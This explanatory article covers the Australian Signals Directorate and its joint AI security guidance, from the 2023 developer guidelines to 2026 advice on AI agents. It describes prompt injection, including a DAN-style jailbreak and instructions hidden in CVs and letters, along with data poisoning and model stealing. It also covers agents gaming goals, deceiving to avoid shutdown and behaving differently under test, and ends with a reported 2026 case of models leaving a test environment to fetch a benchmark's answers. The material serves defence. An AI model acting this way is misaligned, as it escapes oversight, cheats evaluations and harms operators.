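# The Australian Signals Directorate and its international guidance on AI security

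## The agency, its partners and the 2023 guidelines for AI developers

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is Australia's agency for foreign signals intelligence, cyber security and offensive cyber operations. Since 2023 it has also published advice on how to build, buy, deploy and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely. It issues most of this advice jointly with agencies of allied countries. Its closest partners are agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together with Australia form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

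### Three jobs in one agency

The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) oldest job is signals intelligence, the covert collection of foreign communications. The agency descends from a Second World War codebreaking unit, and Australia set up its direct forerunner, the Defence Signals Bureau, in 1947. Parliament first wrote the agency's functions into law in the Intelligence Services Act 2001, according to *REDSPICE* (2022), its expansion blueprint. Since 2018 ASD has been a statutory agency within the Defence portfolio, and its Director-General, Abigail Bradshaw, reports to the Minister for Defence.

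The *ASD Corporate Plan 2026-27* lists the seven functions that the Act gives ASD. They include supporting military operations, disrupting cybercrime based offshore, and giving cyber security advice to Australian governments, businesses and individuals. For the first two, ASD carries out offensive cyber operations, in which its staff break into or disable the computers of foreign adversaries and criminals. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a watchdog with the powers of a standing royal commission, oversees all of this work, and a parliamentary committee examines ASD's administration and spending.

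ASD's public advice comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), the part of the agency that monitors threats, publishes guidance and helps organisations during incidents. The ACSC's head is one of four senior officials directly below the Director-General. ASD calls itself both "poacher" and "gamekeeper" because it breaks into foreign networks and also tells Australians how to keep intruders out of theirs. This dual role explains much of its standing as an adviser.

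*Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reported that ASD notified organisations of potential malicious activity more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026, almost 80% more than the year before. ASD addressed about half of those notifications to individual organisations, and more than half of these drew on secret material it had cleared for release. The tip-offs helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. Because the figures cover hacking in general, they are good evidence that ASD sees a lot of what attackers do but weaker evidence that it understands AI.

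### REDSPICE

In March 2022 the Australian government announced the largest expansion in ASD's history. REDSPICE (Resilience, Effects, Defence, Space, Intelligence, Cyber, Enablers) provides 9.9 billion Australian dollars over the ten years to 2030–31. The blueprint set these targets:

- 1,900 new roles
- three times the existing offensive cyber capability
- twice the "cyber-hunt" activity, meaning searches for intruders already inside a network
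- four times the overseas footprint, and 40% of staff outside Canberra

AI appears throughout the plan but has no separate budget. ASD promised to scale up AI and machine learning and to deliver "AI-supported offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", but it gave no measure that outsiders could use to check whether it had done so.

The headline sum also makes the plan look a little bigger than it is. iTnews' *Talent crisis raises questions over $10bn REDSPICE cyber plan* put spending over the first four years at $4.2 billion, of which less than 15% was new money. The opposition at the time doubted that ASD could find the people it needed, and the plan started slowly. In 2023 Rachel Noble, then Director-General, told a Senate committee that faults in the government's new security-vetting system had left ASD "not in as strong a position" as it could have been, according to InnovationAus'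 *Security clearance issues threaten ASD’s REDSPICE workforce boost*.

ASD grew from roughly 2,300 staff when the plan began to over 4,000 by mid-2025, according to the Cootamundra Herald's *ASD boosts cyber monitoring amid low reporting*. The agency achieved most of its planned growth in about three years.

Spending on REDSPICE is harder to trace because the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) does not separate it from the rest of its budget. ASD's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026) show total resourcing rising from an estimated $2.39 billion in 2025–26 to $2.59 billion in 2026–27, then falling to $2.33 billion in 2028–29 as capital funding declines. Employee costs grow over most of the period, from $725 million to $839 million by 2029–30, which would fit a programme that has bought much of its equipment and now has to pay its staff. ASD also withholds its average staffing level, which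 other agencies publish, and marks the figure "nfp", for "not for publication".

There is little evidence of ASD's results beyond its own reporting. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the agency rated all five of its performance objectives as met. For intelligence and offensive operations, it based the rating on whether its government customers confirmed that the work had a high impact. Outside scrutiny of the REDSPICE programme is limited. Medianet (2024) reported that the parliamentary intelligence committee noted the programme's "rapid pace and ambition" in 2024 and asked ASD for an extra update after each of its regular submissions. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has so far only listed the programme as a possible audit topic. In *Australian Signals Directorate’s implementation of REDSPICE*, it writes that it "could" examine whether the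 programme has met its objectives. ASD also has a REDSPICE Advisory Board, which it calls external and independent. According to the annual report, the board advises the Director-General, who also chairs it.

### ASD's rules for its own AI

ASD uses AI as well as advising on it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Signals Directorate*, the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) described software that filters large volumes of intercepted data for communications of high interest, so that analysts can concentrate on the gravest threats. Other systems help to detect cyber incidents early or combine data from several sources for the armed forces. The paper, dated January 2023, binds this work to five principles:

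- AI must be lawful and appropriate.
- It must support human decision-making, with human judgement "central".
- It must be reliable and secure against outside interference.
- It must be accurate and fair, which includes an effort to remove unintended bias.
- It must be accountable, transparent and explainable, with human oversight at every stage of development.

ASD qualifies the last principle by saying it will balance openness against the need to protect its secrets. The public therefore depends on people with security clearance to check what ASD does not disclose. Two internal committees do some of this checking, one for data and technology and one for legal compliance. Outside the agency, the Inspector-General reviews legality and propriety, and ASD gives the parliamentary committee a yearly submission on its AI-based intelligence capabilities. ASD has also committed to keeping a human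 involved in "significant or difficult" decisions based on AI.

Much of the framework was unfinished when ASD published it. ASD wrote that standards for accuracy, monitoring and the continued fitness of a model "will be developed", and the paper contains no thresholds. The framework is still in force. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) cover the department and the armed forces and leave ASD to apply its own framework.

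### How agencies make joint guidance

Joint guidance, which ASD also calls "co-sealed", is advice that one or more lead agencies draft and agencies of several countries then issue under their names. Every agency announces the result as its own news, so it is easy to confuse leading a publication with signing it. ASD's annual report separates the two. In 2024–25 the agency led six joint Five Eyes publications, on subjects such as event logging and denial-of-service attacks, and none was about AI. The report lists *AI Data Security*, from May 2025, separately, among products to which ASD only "contributed".

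Signing the 2023 guidelines for AI developers commits an agency to very little. The signatories provide the text "as is", accept no liability for loss or damage from its use, and endorse no product. No agency undertakes to enforce the advice or to follow it in its own systems. Each agency lends its reputation and its channels for reaching readers in its own country. Governments can later build on such texts. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, for example, refers readers to two of them.

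ASD says it cooperates with partner agencies to gain access to their expertise and their view of threats. The British NCSC (National Cyber Security Centre) presented the 2023 guidelines as a global effort that built on the UK's AI Safety Summit, held the same month. Joint guidance also helps AI companies, which sell the same product in many countries and can follow one set of recommendations more easily than eighteen. The need for agreement probably makes the guidelines more general, since a text that so many agencies can sign will contain few demands that any of them would find awkward.

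ASD led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which it wrote with 14 agencies from 10 other countries, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Three months later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) led *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which ASD signed. The two newest entries in the table are ASD's supply-chain guidance, which Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* page dates to October 2025, and the principles on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), which a second Digital Policy Alert entry dates to December 2025. The US partner on the principles was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

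| Date | Publication | Lead | Partner countries besides the lead | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASD leads or co-leads** | | | | |
| November 2023 | Introduction to AI | ASD | None | Individuals, businesses, government |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | ASD | 10 | Medium and large organisations that use AI |
| October 2025 | Guidance on AI and machine learning supply chains | ASD | Not listed | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
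| December 2025 | Principles for AI in operational technology | CISA and ASD | 5 | Operators of critical infrastructure |
| **Others lead, ASD signs** | | | | |
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | NCSC (UK) and CISA (US) | 16 | Providers of AI systems |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA (US) | 4 | Organisations that run AI systems others have built |
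| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA (US) | Five Eyes partners | Organisations that train or operate AI |

In 2026 ASD and its partners turned to AI agents, systems that plan and act through tools with little human intervention.

### The 2023 guidelines for developers

The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, the first of the large joint texts, appeared on 27 November 2023. CISA (2023) counted 23 co-sealing organisations. They came from 18 countries, including every G7 member. According to Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development*, the text was the first of its kind to win global agreement.

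A model is the part of an AI system that has learned to recognise patterns. It learns them from examples, called training data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

Attackers can target each of these parts. In data poisoning, they alter the data a system learns from. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) gave an example in an introduction to AI that it published three days before the guidelines. If a system learns to recognise objects from a large number of pictures, someone who alters the pictures can make it decide wrongly. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. Attackers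 can also copy a model's weights, or send it so many questions that they can rebuild its behaviour from the answers.

The full guidelines, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) publishes on its advice website, are based on a principle called "secure by design". Under this principle, manufacturers should build in security from the start and take responsibility for what happens to their customers, so that customers do not have to add protection afterwards. The agencies apply it to AI because a company that buys an AI component usually lacks the knowledge to judge its risks, and there may be several suppliers between that company and the people who trained the model. They therefore put the burden on the provider. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users further down the supply chain what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely. The agencies concede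 that building in security takes "significant resources", but argue that it avoids costly redesigns later.

The guidelines divide their advice into four stages of a system's life, beginning with design. A provider should first be confident that AI is the right tool for the task, then work out how users and wider society would be affected if the AI component misbehaved or an attacker took control of it. If the component can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider should restrict which actions are possible. Developers should treat models from outside as untrusted code and open them in an isolated environment, because a file of weights can contain code that runs on the machine that loads it.

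The guidance on **development** is largely about keeping track of assets. Providers should hold suppliers of data, models and software to the standards they apply to other software, and have an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier doesn't meet them. They should record where training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail. They should also treat logs as sensitive data, since logs can contain whatever users typed.

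At **deployment**, the agencies want developers to guard against theft by protecting the model's weights with ordinary access controls and monitoring queries for attempts to reconstruct the model from outside. As soon as training ends, the developer should compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, so that others can check that they have the genuine version. Providers should release a system only after security tests such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They should also make the safest setting the default, or preferably the only option, and give customers audit logs at no extra charge.

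The last stage, **operation and maintenance**, covers AI systems after release, when their behaviour can still change. Providers should watch for sudden and gradual shifts in a system's behaviour and log its inputs, within the limits of privacy law. Because changes to the data, model or prompts can alter what the system does, providers should test a major update as they would a new version. They should also let outside researchers look for flaws and report them.

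Most of this is sound engineering, and little of it is specific to AI. The guidelines describe good practice but do not define how much is enough. They set no minimum number of tests and no standard of protection for model weights that would stop, say, a hostile state. There is no sign that the agencies drew on secret intelligence. They cite academic research from 2016 for the claim that attackers can rebuild a model by querying it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 16 organisations that the agencies thank for contributing. Their involvement adds practical knowledge to the advice, but it also means that companies expected to follow the guidelines had a say in how demanding they would be.

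ASD was a partner in the guidelines. Its ACSC is listed as a signatory after the two lead agencies and two other American agencies, and no public record identifies any particular passage as its work. ASD's own contribution, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, came two months later. In announcing it, CISA described it as primarily for users of AI systems and referred developers to the November guidelines.

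## Advice on using and deploying AI systems

Most organisations that use AI subscribe to a service such as ChatGPT, or buy a model and run it on their own computers, rather than train one. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, from January 2024, is for both kinds of organisation. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, is more technical and is only for organisations that run a model themselves.

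### Five threats

In *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe five threats. Two of them, hallucination and leaks of private data, can cause harm without an attacker.

An attacker can poison training data by adding records, changing existing ones, or planting false material at a source that the organisation later copies. Attackers can also target fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. User feedback is another risk, because a model that learns from ratings of its answers will also learn from dishonest ratings. Poisoning can be hard to notice. In one variant, described in a later guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the model performs normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input.

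Input manipulation happens while a system is in use and doesn't involve tampering with its training data. One form is prompt injection. The agencies' example is the "Do Anything Now" prompt, which told ChatGPT to play a character with no safety restrictions. OpenAI tried to block it, but new versions got around its efforts several times. The instructions can also be placed in a document. The Record describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the employer's AI system to approve it for interview, which the system may follow as a command.

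Both tricks exploit how a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, handles text. The model receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence and predicts which token, or fragment of text, should come next. The British NCSC explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that an LLM does not distinguish between data and instructions.

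The other form of input manipulation is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that the model misjudges it. The agencies imagine a music-sharing site that uses AI to check uploads for copyright. A user who slightly speeds up a protected song may get it past the check, although listeners would still recognise it.

An AI system hallucinates when it produces false statements that look correct. In 2023 a federal judge in New York reportedly found at least six invented cases in a legal brief. The lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research and said in an affidavit that he had not known its answers could be false.

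Staff can leak private data and intellectual property by typing them into an AI system whose provider trains on user inputs, because the system's later answers to other people may draw on them. Cyber Daily's *ASD releases guide for small businesses combating AI scams* (2026) reports that a former contractor of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state disaster agency, put more than 12,000 rows of a spreadsheet into ChatGPT. The rows included names, addresses and health data, and the upload may have affected up to 3,000 people. The state government found no evidence that any of the data had become public.

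Model stealing is the copying of a model through its answers. In the agencies' example, a competitor queries an insurance company's quoting model until it can replicate the model, and so benefits from the company's investment without paying for it. The agencies put the extraction of training data under the same heading. In November 2023, researchers reported that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it output training data, some of it personal, at a much higher rate than in normal use.

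### Twelve questions for organisations

After describing the threats, the agencies list twelve questions that an organisation should ask about its AI system. Most of the questions address one or two threats, though the agencies do not sort them that way.

| Threat | Questions | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Do we enforce multi-factor authentication? How do we manage privileged access? How do we manage backups? Is the system secure by design, including its supply chain? | A second proof of identity at login, few accounts with access to training data, clean copies to retrain from, suppliers that are open about development and testing |
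| Input manipulation | Do we log and monitor the system? | Watching for rapid, repetitive prompts and for changes in the system's output |
| Hallucination | Do we understand the system's limits? Do we have qualified staff? Do we run health checks? | Knowing the error rates, training staff on how far to rely on answers, checking for declining performance |
| Leaks of private data and intellectual property | How will the system affect our privacy obligations? | Finding out where data goes and whether the provider trains on it, using private versions where possible |
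| Model stealing | Multi-factor authentication, privileged access and monitoring again | Limits on who can reach the model and its data, alerts for attempts to copy them |
| All of the above | Have we implemented our country's security framework? Can we run a trial? What will we do if something goes wrong? | Existing security measures first, a low-stakes test, an incident plan that includes AI |

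Four of the questions relate to poisoning, but there is little on prompt injection beyond monitoring, which may reveal an attack without preventing it.

The advice on model stealing also has a gap. Multi-factor authentication and access limits stop an intruder from copying the model file, but they don't stop the insurer's competitor, who asks for quotes as any customer would. Monitoring for repetitive prompts might catch the competitor, but the agencies mention such prompts only as a sign of automated prompt injection.

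The agencies suggest updating a model's training data with data from normal use to keep the model accurate as the world changes. This could create a risk, because anyone who can use the system can then contribute to its training data, including an attacker who wants to poison it.

### Running a model that somebody else built

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands the deployment and operation stages of the 2023 guidelines. It is for organisations that run an externally developed system on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not cover customers of an AI service that another company operates, and New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC-NZ, also notes this limit in *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024). NSA (2024) announced that the guidance was intended for defence companies and owners of national security systems, which helps explain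 why some of the measures are so demanding.

The agencies start with the computing environment, because a new AI system usually joins an existing network. They want the person responsible for the organisation's cyber security to be responsible for the AI system too. The developer should supply a threat model, which describes how attackers might target the system, and the buyer should use it to plan defences. The AI model should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts its access to other systems. Staff should assume that an intruder may already be inside the network, and they need a way to cut all inbound connections to the AI model in a major incident.

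Protection should be continuous and start before the system goes live. Staff should inspect a new model in a separate zone and scan it for malicious code before they let it onto the main network. They should store a hash of every release and retest the model after each modification. If an update causes trouble, they should be able to return quickly to the last version that worked. Programs that connect to the model should have to prove their identity, and operators should check and clean all inputs to reduce the risk of prompt injection.

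The agencies recommend that outside experts try to break into an AI system when it is ready to deploy. Once the system is running, the agencies ask for strict access controls and regular maintenance. Administrators should use multi-factor authentication and dedicated secure computers. Each new version of the model should get a full evaluation of its accuracy, performance and security, and logs should have backups that nobody can alter.

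The agencies single out model weights because so much expense ends up in them. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, large amounts of data that may be sensitive, and technical refinements. A thief who copies the weights gets the product of all this at once. The agencies therefore ask for stronger protection than they do for most other parts of the system:

- Only a small set of privileged users should have access, and two of them should have to act together.
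- The organisation should encrypt the weights in storage and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect them.
- The weights should sit in a protected vault or a highly restricted part of the network.
- Interfaces should return only the data that a task requires, which makes it harder to work backwards from a model's answers to its training data.
- Where feasible, operators should switch off unneeded hardware connections and guard against attacks that read secrets from a machine's physical emissions.

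These measures offer less protection for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. An organisation that fine-tunes such a model on its own records still has a reason to guard the fine-tuned version, because an attacker may be able to extract some of those records from it.

### An invented example: the insurer's quoting model

Suppose an insurer buys a language model to quote car insurance premiums and runs it on its own servers. The model reads each customer's application and any letters attached to it. Every three months the insurer fine-tunes the model on recent claims.

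An employee tries to poison the model by deleting claims for one type of van to make it look safe and cheap to insure. Access controls limit how many employees could do this, and a version control system records who changed what. If the employee succeeds anyway, the evaluation after fine-tuning may show an unexplained drop in premiums for the van, and the insurer can go back to the previous model. These measures do not help with records that were already false when the insurer first stored them, such as fraudulent claims. Hashes cannot detect these records either, because they only prove that a file has not changed. The insurer also has to trust the supplier about the original training data, which it probably cannot inspect.

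A customer tries prompt injection by sending a letter with a line hidden in white text that tells the model to quote the lowest possible premium. Input checks may remove the line, and if they fail, the sandbox stops the model from reaching the insurer's payment system. But a customer who keeps rewording the instruction may find a version that works. The British NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns that no product can fully remove this risk. The insurer could limit its losses by having ordinary software reject any premium below a fixed minimum, a check on the model's output that *Deploying AI Systems Securely* does not call for.

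The encryption, the isolated storage and the rule that two people must act together would make it hard for a competitor to steal the model file, but copying the model by collecting its answers is easier. If the insurer's monitoring raises an alarm when one account requests more than 500 quotes in a day, a competitor with 50 accounts could request 200 from each without triggering it. That would yield 10,000 quotes a day, or 300,000 in a month. A lower limit would slow this down but also flag honest brokers who need many quotes.

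### Data, media and industrial equipment

The agencies returned to poisoning in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which combines ten general practices, such as encryption and digital signatures, with a closer look at three risks. The first is the data supply chain, partly because some large datasets are lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different content there. The agencies cite 2023 research estimating that an attacker could poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Curators can counter this by publishing a hash of each item, so that users can discard whatever has changed. Pages crawled from the open web have no trusted original to compare with, and the agencies advise against using them without the resources to check them. For the second risk, maliciously modified data, the agencies recommend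 removing statistically odd records and adding more clean data, but they concede that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor". The third risk is data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually diverges from its training data. The agencies suggest that slow change is probably drift and abrupt change is probably an attack. An attacker could avoid suspicion under that rule by poisoning the data slowly.

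In January 2025, ASD joined the NSA and two other agencies in issuing guidance on faked images, video and audio (NSA, 2025). It recommends Content Credentials, which are records of a file's origin and edits. The creator's software or camera signs the record cryptographically, so any later change to the signed part invalidates the signature. Because someone can still strip the record from the file, a "durable" version adds an invisible watermark and a fingerprint (a value computed from the content), either of which can be used to find the original record in a database. These measures cannot prove that a picture is true, because the signature shows only who vouches for the record. A missing record does not prove a picture false either, since people may leave it out to protect their privacy. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, assessed the same techniques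 at Microsoft, which co-founded the group that sets the standard. They found that attackers can make authentic media appear synthetic and vice versa. They judged that a signed record linked to a watermark can give high-confidence results, but that fingerprints are useful mainly for manual investigation. They also concluded that conventional offline cameras cannot provide high confidence without built-in secure hardware.

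CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses safety as well as security, because a wrong output in a power station or water plant can injure people. Its four principles tell operators to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. AI may also respond too slowly for industrial control, and a fault in an AI system that controls equipment directly can escalate before operators notice. The agencies want a person involved in critical actions and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, so operators should make sure staff stay practised at running the plant by hand. Data should flow out of the industrial network to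 the AI system without giving the system a permanent connection back in.

In October 2025, ASD also published a guide to AI supply chains for buyers of AI components. The guide gained seven co-sealing agencies and new advice on quarantining outside data in March 2026, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). ASD's January 2026 guide for small businesses, which NCSC-NZ (2026) also published, warns about leaks, unreliable output and weak suppliers.

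### How much of this is ordinary IT security?

A security manager might object that most of this advice applies to any computer system, and that it offers neither priorities nor a way to measure success.

The agencies accept that much of the advice is ordinary, and they have a good reason to keep it that way. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* describes AI systems as "software systems", and the principles for operational technology advise operators to assess AI within their existing security frameworks. An attacker who wants a model's weights may well use a stolen password or an unpatched server, and the organisation already has people and tools to deal with both. A separate security programme for AI would cost more and could leave gaps between the two.

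This reasoning holds for theft of the model file and for access to training data, but it is weaker for poisoning. An organisation cannot simply patch a poisoned model as it would faulty software, and may have to find clean data and retrain the model.

Prompt injection fits the comparison worst. The agencies recommend defending against it by cleaning inputs, a familiar defence against attacks such as SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but an LLM has no separate channel for data. The NCSC, which signed both 2024 documents, now advises security teams to stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and to concentrate on limiting the damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC says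 an LLM may be the wrong choice for an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* and *Deploying AI Systems Securely* tell organisations to weigh the risks but give no comparable warning about LLMs.

The complaint that the guidance lacks clear priorities is mostly fair. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* ends with eight "particularly important" measures, but they are unranked and range from strict access controls to keeping up with new threats. Many of its recommendations refer to a set of minimum security goals from CISA and the US standards institute NIST, which gives readers some idea of where to start. In its supply-chain guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre leaves each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment. That suits a bank with a security department better than a small firm, which may lack the expertise to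 make one.

The agencies offer even less guidance on measuring success. They tell operators to confirm that an updated model performs "within acceptable limits" but leave them to set those limits. The principles for operational technology include a worked example with targets, in which a fictional operator uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its success metrics are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. All three measure the AI system's business benefit rather than its resistance to attack. The example's security requirements are mostly qualitative, such as protecting the operator's data and keeping false alarms "rare". An auditor could use the documents to check which measures an organisation has adopted, but not to decide whether they are enough.

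## Advice on AI agents and misaligned behaviour

An AI agent can immediately carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document, because it has tools for sending emails, running code or changing records. If a chatbot follows the same instruction, it gives a bad answer, which a person may notice before it causes harm.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Its Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ASD is listed first among the authors and the Commonwealth of Australia holds the copyright, which suggests that ASD led the work. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that build, sell or run AI agents.

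The agencies describe an agent as an LLM connected to software tools, outside data, a memory and a planning process. Its operator sets a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, and the agent works out the steps. Some agents create others to handle parts of the task. Every added component gives an attacker another way in. For instance, a phishing email can carry a prompt injection that makes an email-monitoring agent download malware. Errors also spread, because each step builds on the one before.

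The agencies still want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. But they concede that agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems, that the relevant standards are immature, and that rules for human staff do not always work for agents.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

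Privilege comes first because an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. Organisations often grant too many, such as letting a calendar bot read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Agents also identify themselves to other software with secret keys or tokens, and anyone who steals one can act as the agent. The theft does more harm when several agents share a key or the key never expires. Monitoring tools may miss the thief because they look for unusual behaviour, and the requests appear to come from a familiar agent.

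Design and configuration risks arise from choices that organisations make before an agent starts work. A system may check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and reuse the result. In the agencies' example, a company adds another firm's scheduling component to a customer support agent. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps using its stored permissions to reach account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

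Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, and they can cause failures that don't result from any single faulty part. The agencies describe a group of agents that plan, look up information and carry out tasks. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan and pass unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of computing resources. Some then produce false outputs, which other agents accept as true. One agent selects a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the group. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies note that they more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker can attract agents to a tool by writing a persuasive description for it.

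The same connections make it hard to hold anyone accountable. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, each has made only part of the decision, and the evidence is scattered across long, repetitive logs. Investigators may not be able to reproduce the error, because an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them.

### The procurement agent

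The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the tool, the attacker gains the agent's powers and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like the trusted agent's usual work, which delays discovery.

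The compromised tool would have been of little use to the attacker if the agent's access had been narrow, and the fraud would have ended sooner if the logs had looked unusual. Several of the agencies' recommendations apply to this scenario, although the agencies do not match them to it step by step.

| Step in the attack | Recommendations that could interrupt it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
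| The organisation grants broad access and never reviews it | Minimum permissions, short-lived credentials for sensitive actions, a permission check on every request | The agent needs some power over payments to do its job |
| The attacker takes over a minor tool | A list of approved tools, regular verification, checks on what tools send back | Someone can compromise a tool after its last check |
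| Other agents accept the procurement agent's outputs | Separate roles for agents, cross-checks between them | Agents that use the same model may share its mistakes |
| The agent changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval before high-impact actions | The approver needs evidence from outside the agent |
| The logs look normal | Records of the tools and information behind each action, independent monitoring | These reveal an attack but may not prevent it |

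The agencies devote many of their recommendations to cryptographic identity, such as separate keys for each agent and signed commands. These would stop someone impersonating the procurement agent, but they would do less against the attacker in the scenario, who steers the real agent, because that agent's keys are valid. Human approval of payments would probably help most, since it can work even after every earlier control has failed, but the organisation would save less labour than it hoped.

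### Specification gaming, deception and behaviour under test

The agencies draw on AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, when they discuss behavioural risks. These risks can come from the agent itself, without an attacker.

One such idea is specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal as written but defeats the goal's purpose. In the agencies' example, an operator tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they require reboots. The operator also wanted a secure system but did not include that in the goal. The agencies present this as a possibility, writing that agents "may" pursue goals in unforeseen ways and "might" find loopholes.

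The agencies are similarly cautious about agents behaving differently when tested, saying that they "may" do so and putting the word "awareness" in quotation marks. They explain that designers optimise agents to do well on key tests, which can lead the agents to adapt to the situation.

The agencies make a firmer claim about deception, that some AI systems "have demonstrated capacity for strategic deception". They mean giving false information or hiding capabilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a security flaw that it should have reported. The agencies cite no experiment or paper as evidence and name no AI system. Their reading list consists mostly of security standards, government guidance and catalogues of risks. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the deception occurred in a laboratory test or in ordinary work, which matters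 to someone deciding whether to install an agent.

The scenario for behavioural risk also does little to illustrate misaligned behaviour. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security patches, and a malicious insider asks it to patch every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, as the insider asked. The mistake was to give it permission to do so for someone outside the privileged IT group. Much like the procurement agent, it followed instructions and had too much access.

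If agents behave better during tests, a good test result is weaker evidence that they are safe. The agencies recommend varying the timing and conditions of evaluations, comparing what an agent states it will do with what it does, and regularly testing whether it can get around its safeguards. They also admit that the limits of current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

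### What the agencies recommend at each stage

The agencies give more than 100 recommendations across four stages, in no order of priority.

Design is mainly the developer's job. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Developers should set limits on what it can plan and do, and build in points where a person can watch, interrupt or reverse its work. They should also divide functions among separate agents, so that one failure does not compromise the whole system.

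During **development**, builders should train agents in simulated environments, where mistakes do no real harm, and test for specification gaming. The agencies suggest scoring agents on both security and performance, so that an agent doesn't gain by sacrificing one for the other. Evaluations should cover different levels of autonomy, because an agent that is harmless without internet access may be harmful with it. The agencies also recommend filters against prompt injection, but now state that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

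Organisations that deploy an agent should decide who is legally accountable for it and who owns the risk. By default, the agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It should start with little access and gain more in phases, and the organisation should take access away after failures.

During **operation**, staff should monitor the agent's tool calls, internal reasoning and final outputs. A person should approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that wrongly judges an action to be harmless would not ask for approval.

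In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", a rule that covers all four stages. Organisations should never grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and should consider whether a simpler solution, such as dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk. The agencies do not define "low-risk". They tell operators to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility, but set no thresholds.

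### Three incidents in 2026

On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a note about a test at OpenAI. The company had asked a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, to complete a benchmark of their maximum hacking ability. According to ASD, the models went beyond their test environment, connected to the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use, to obtain the benchmark's solution.

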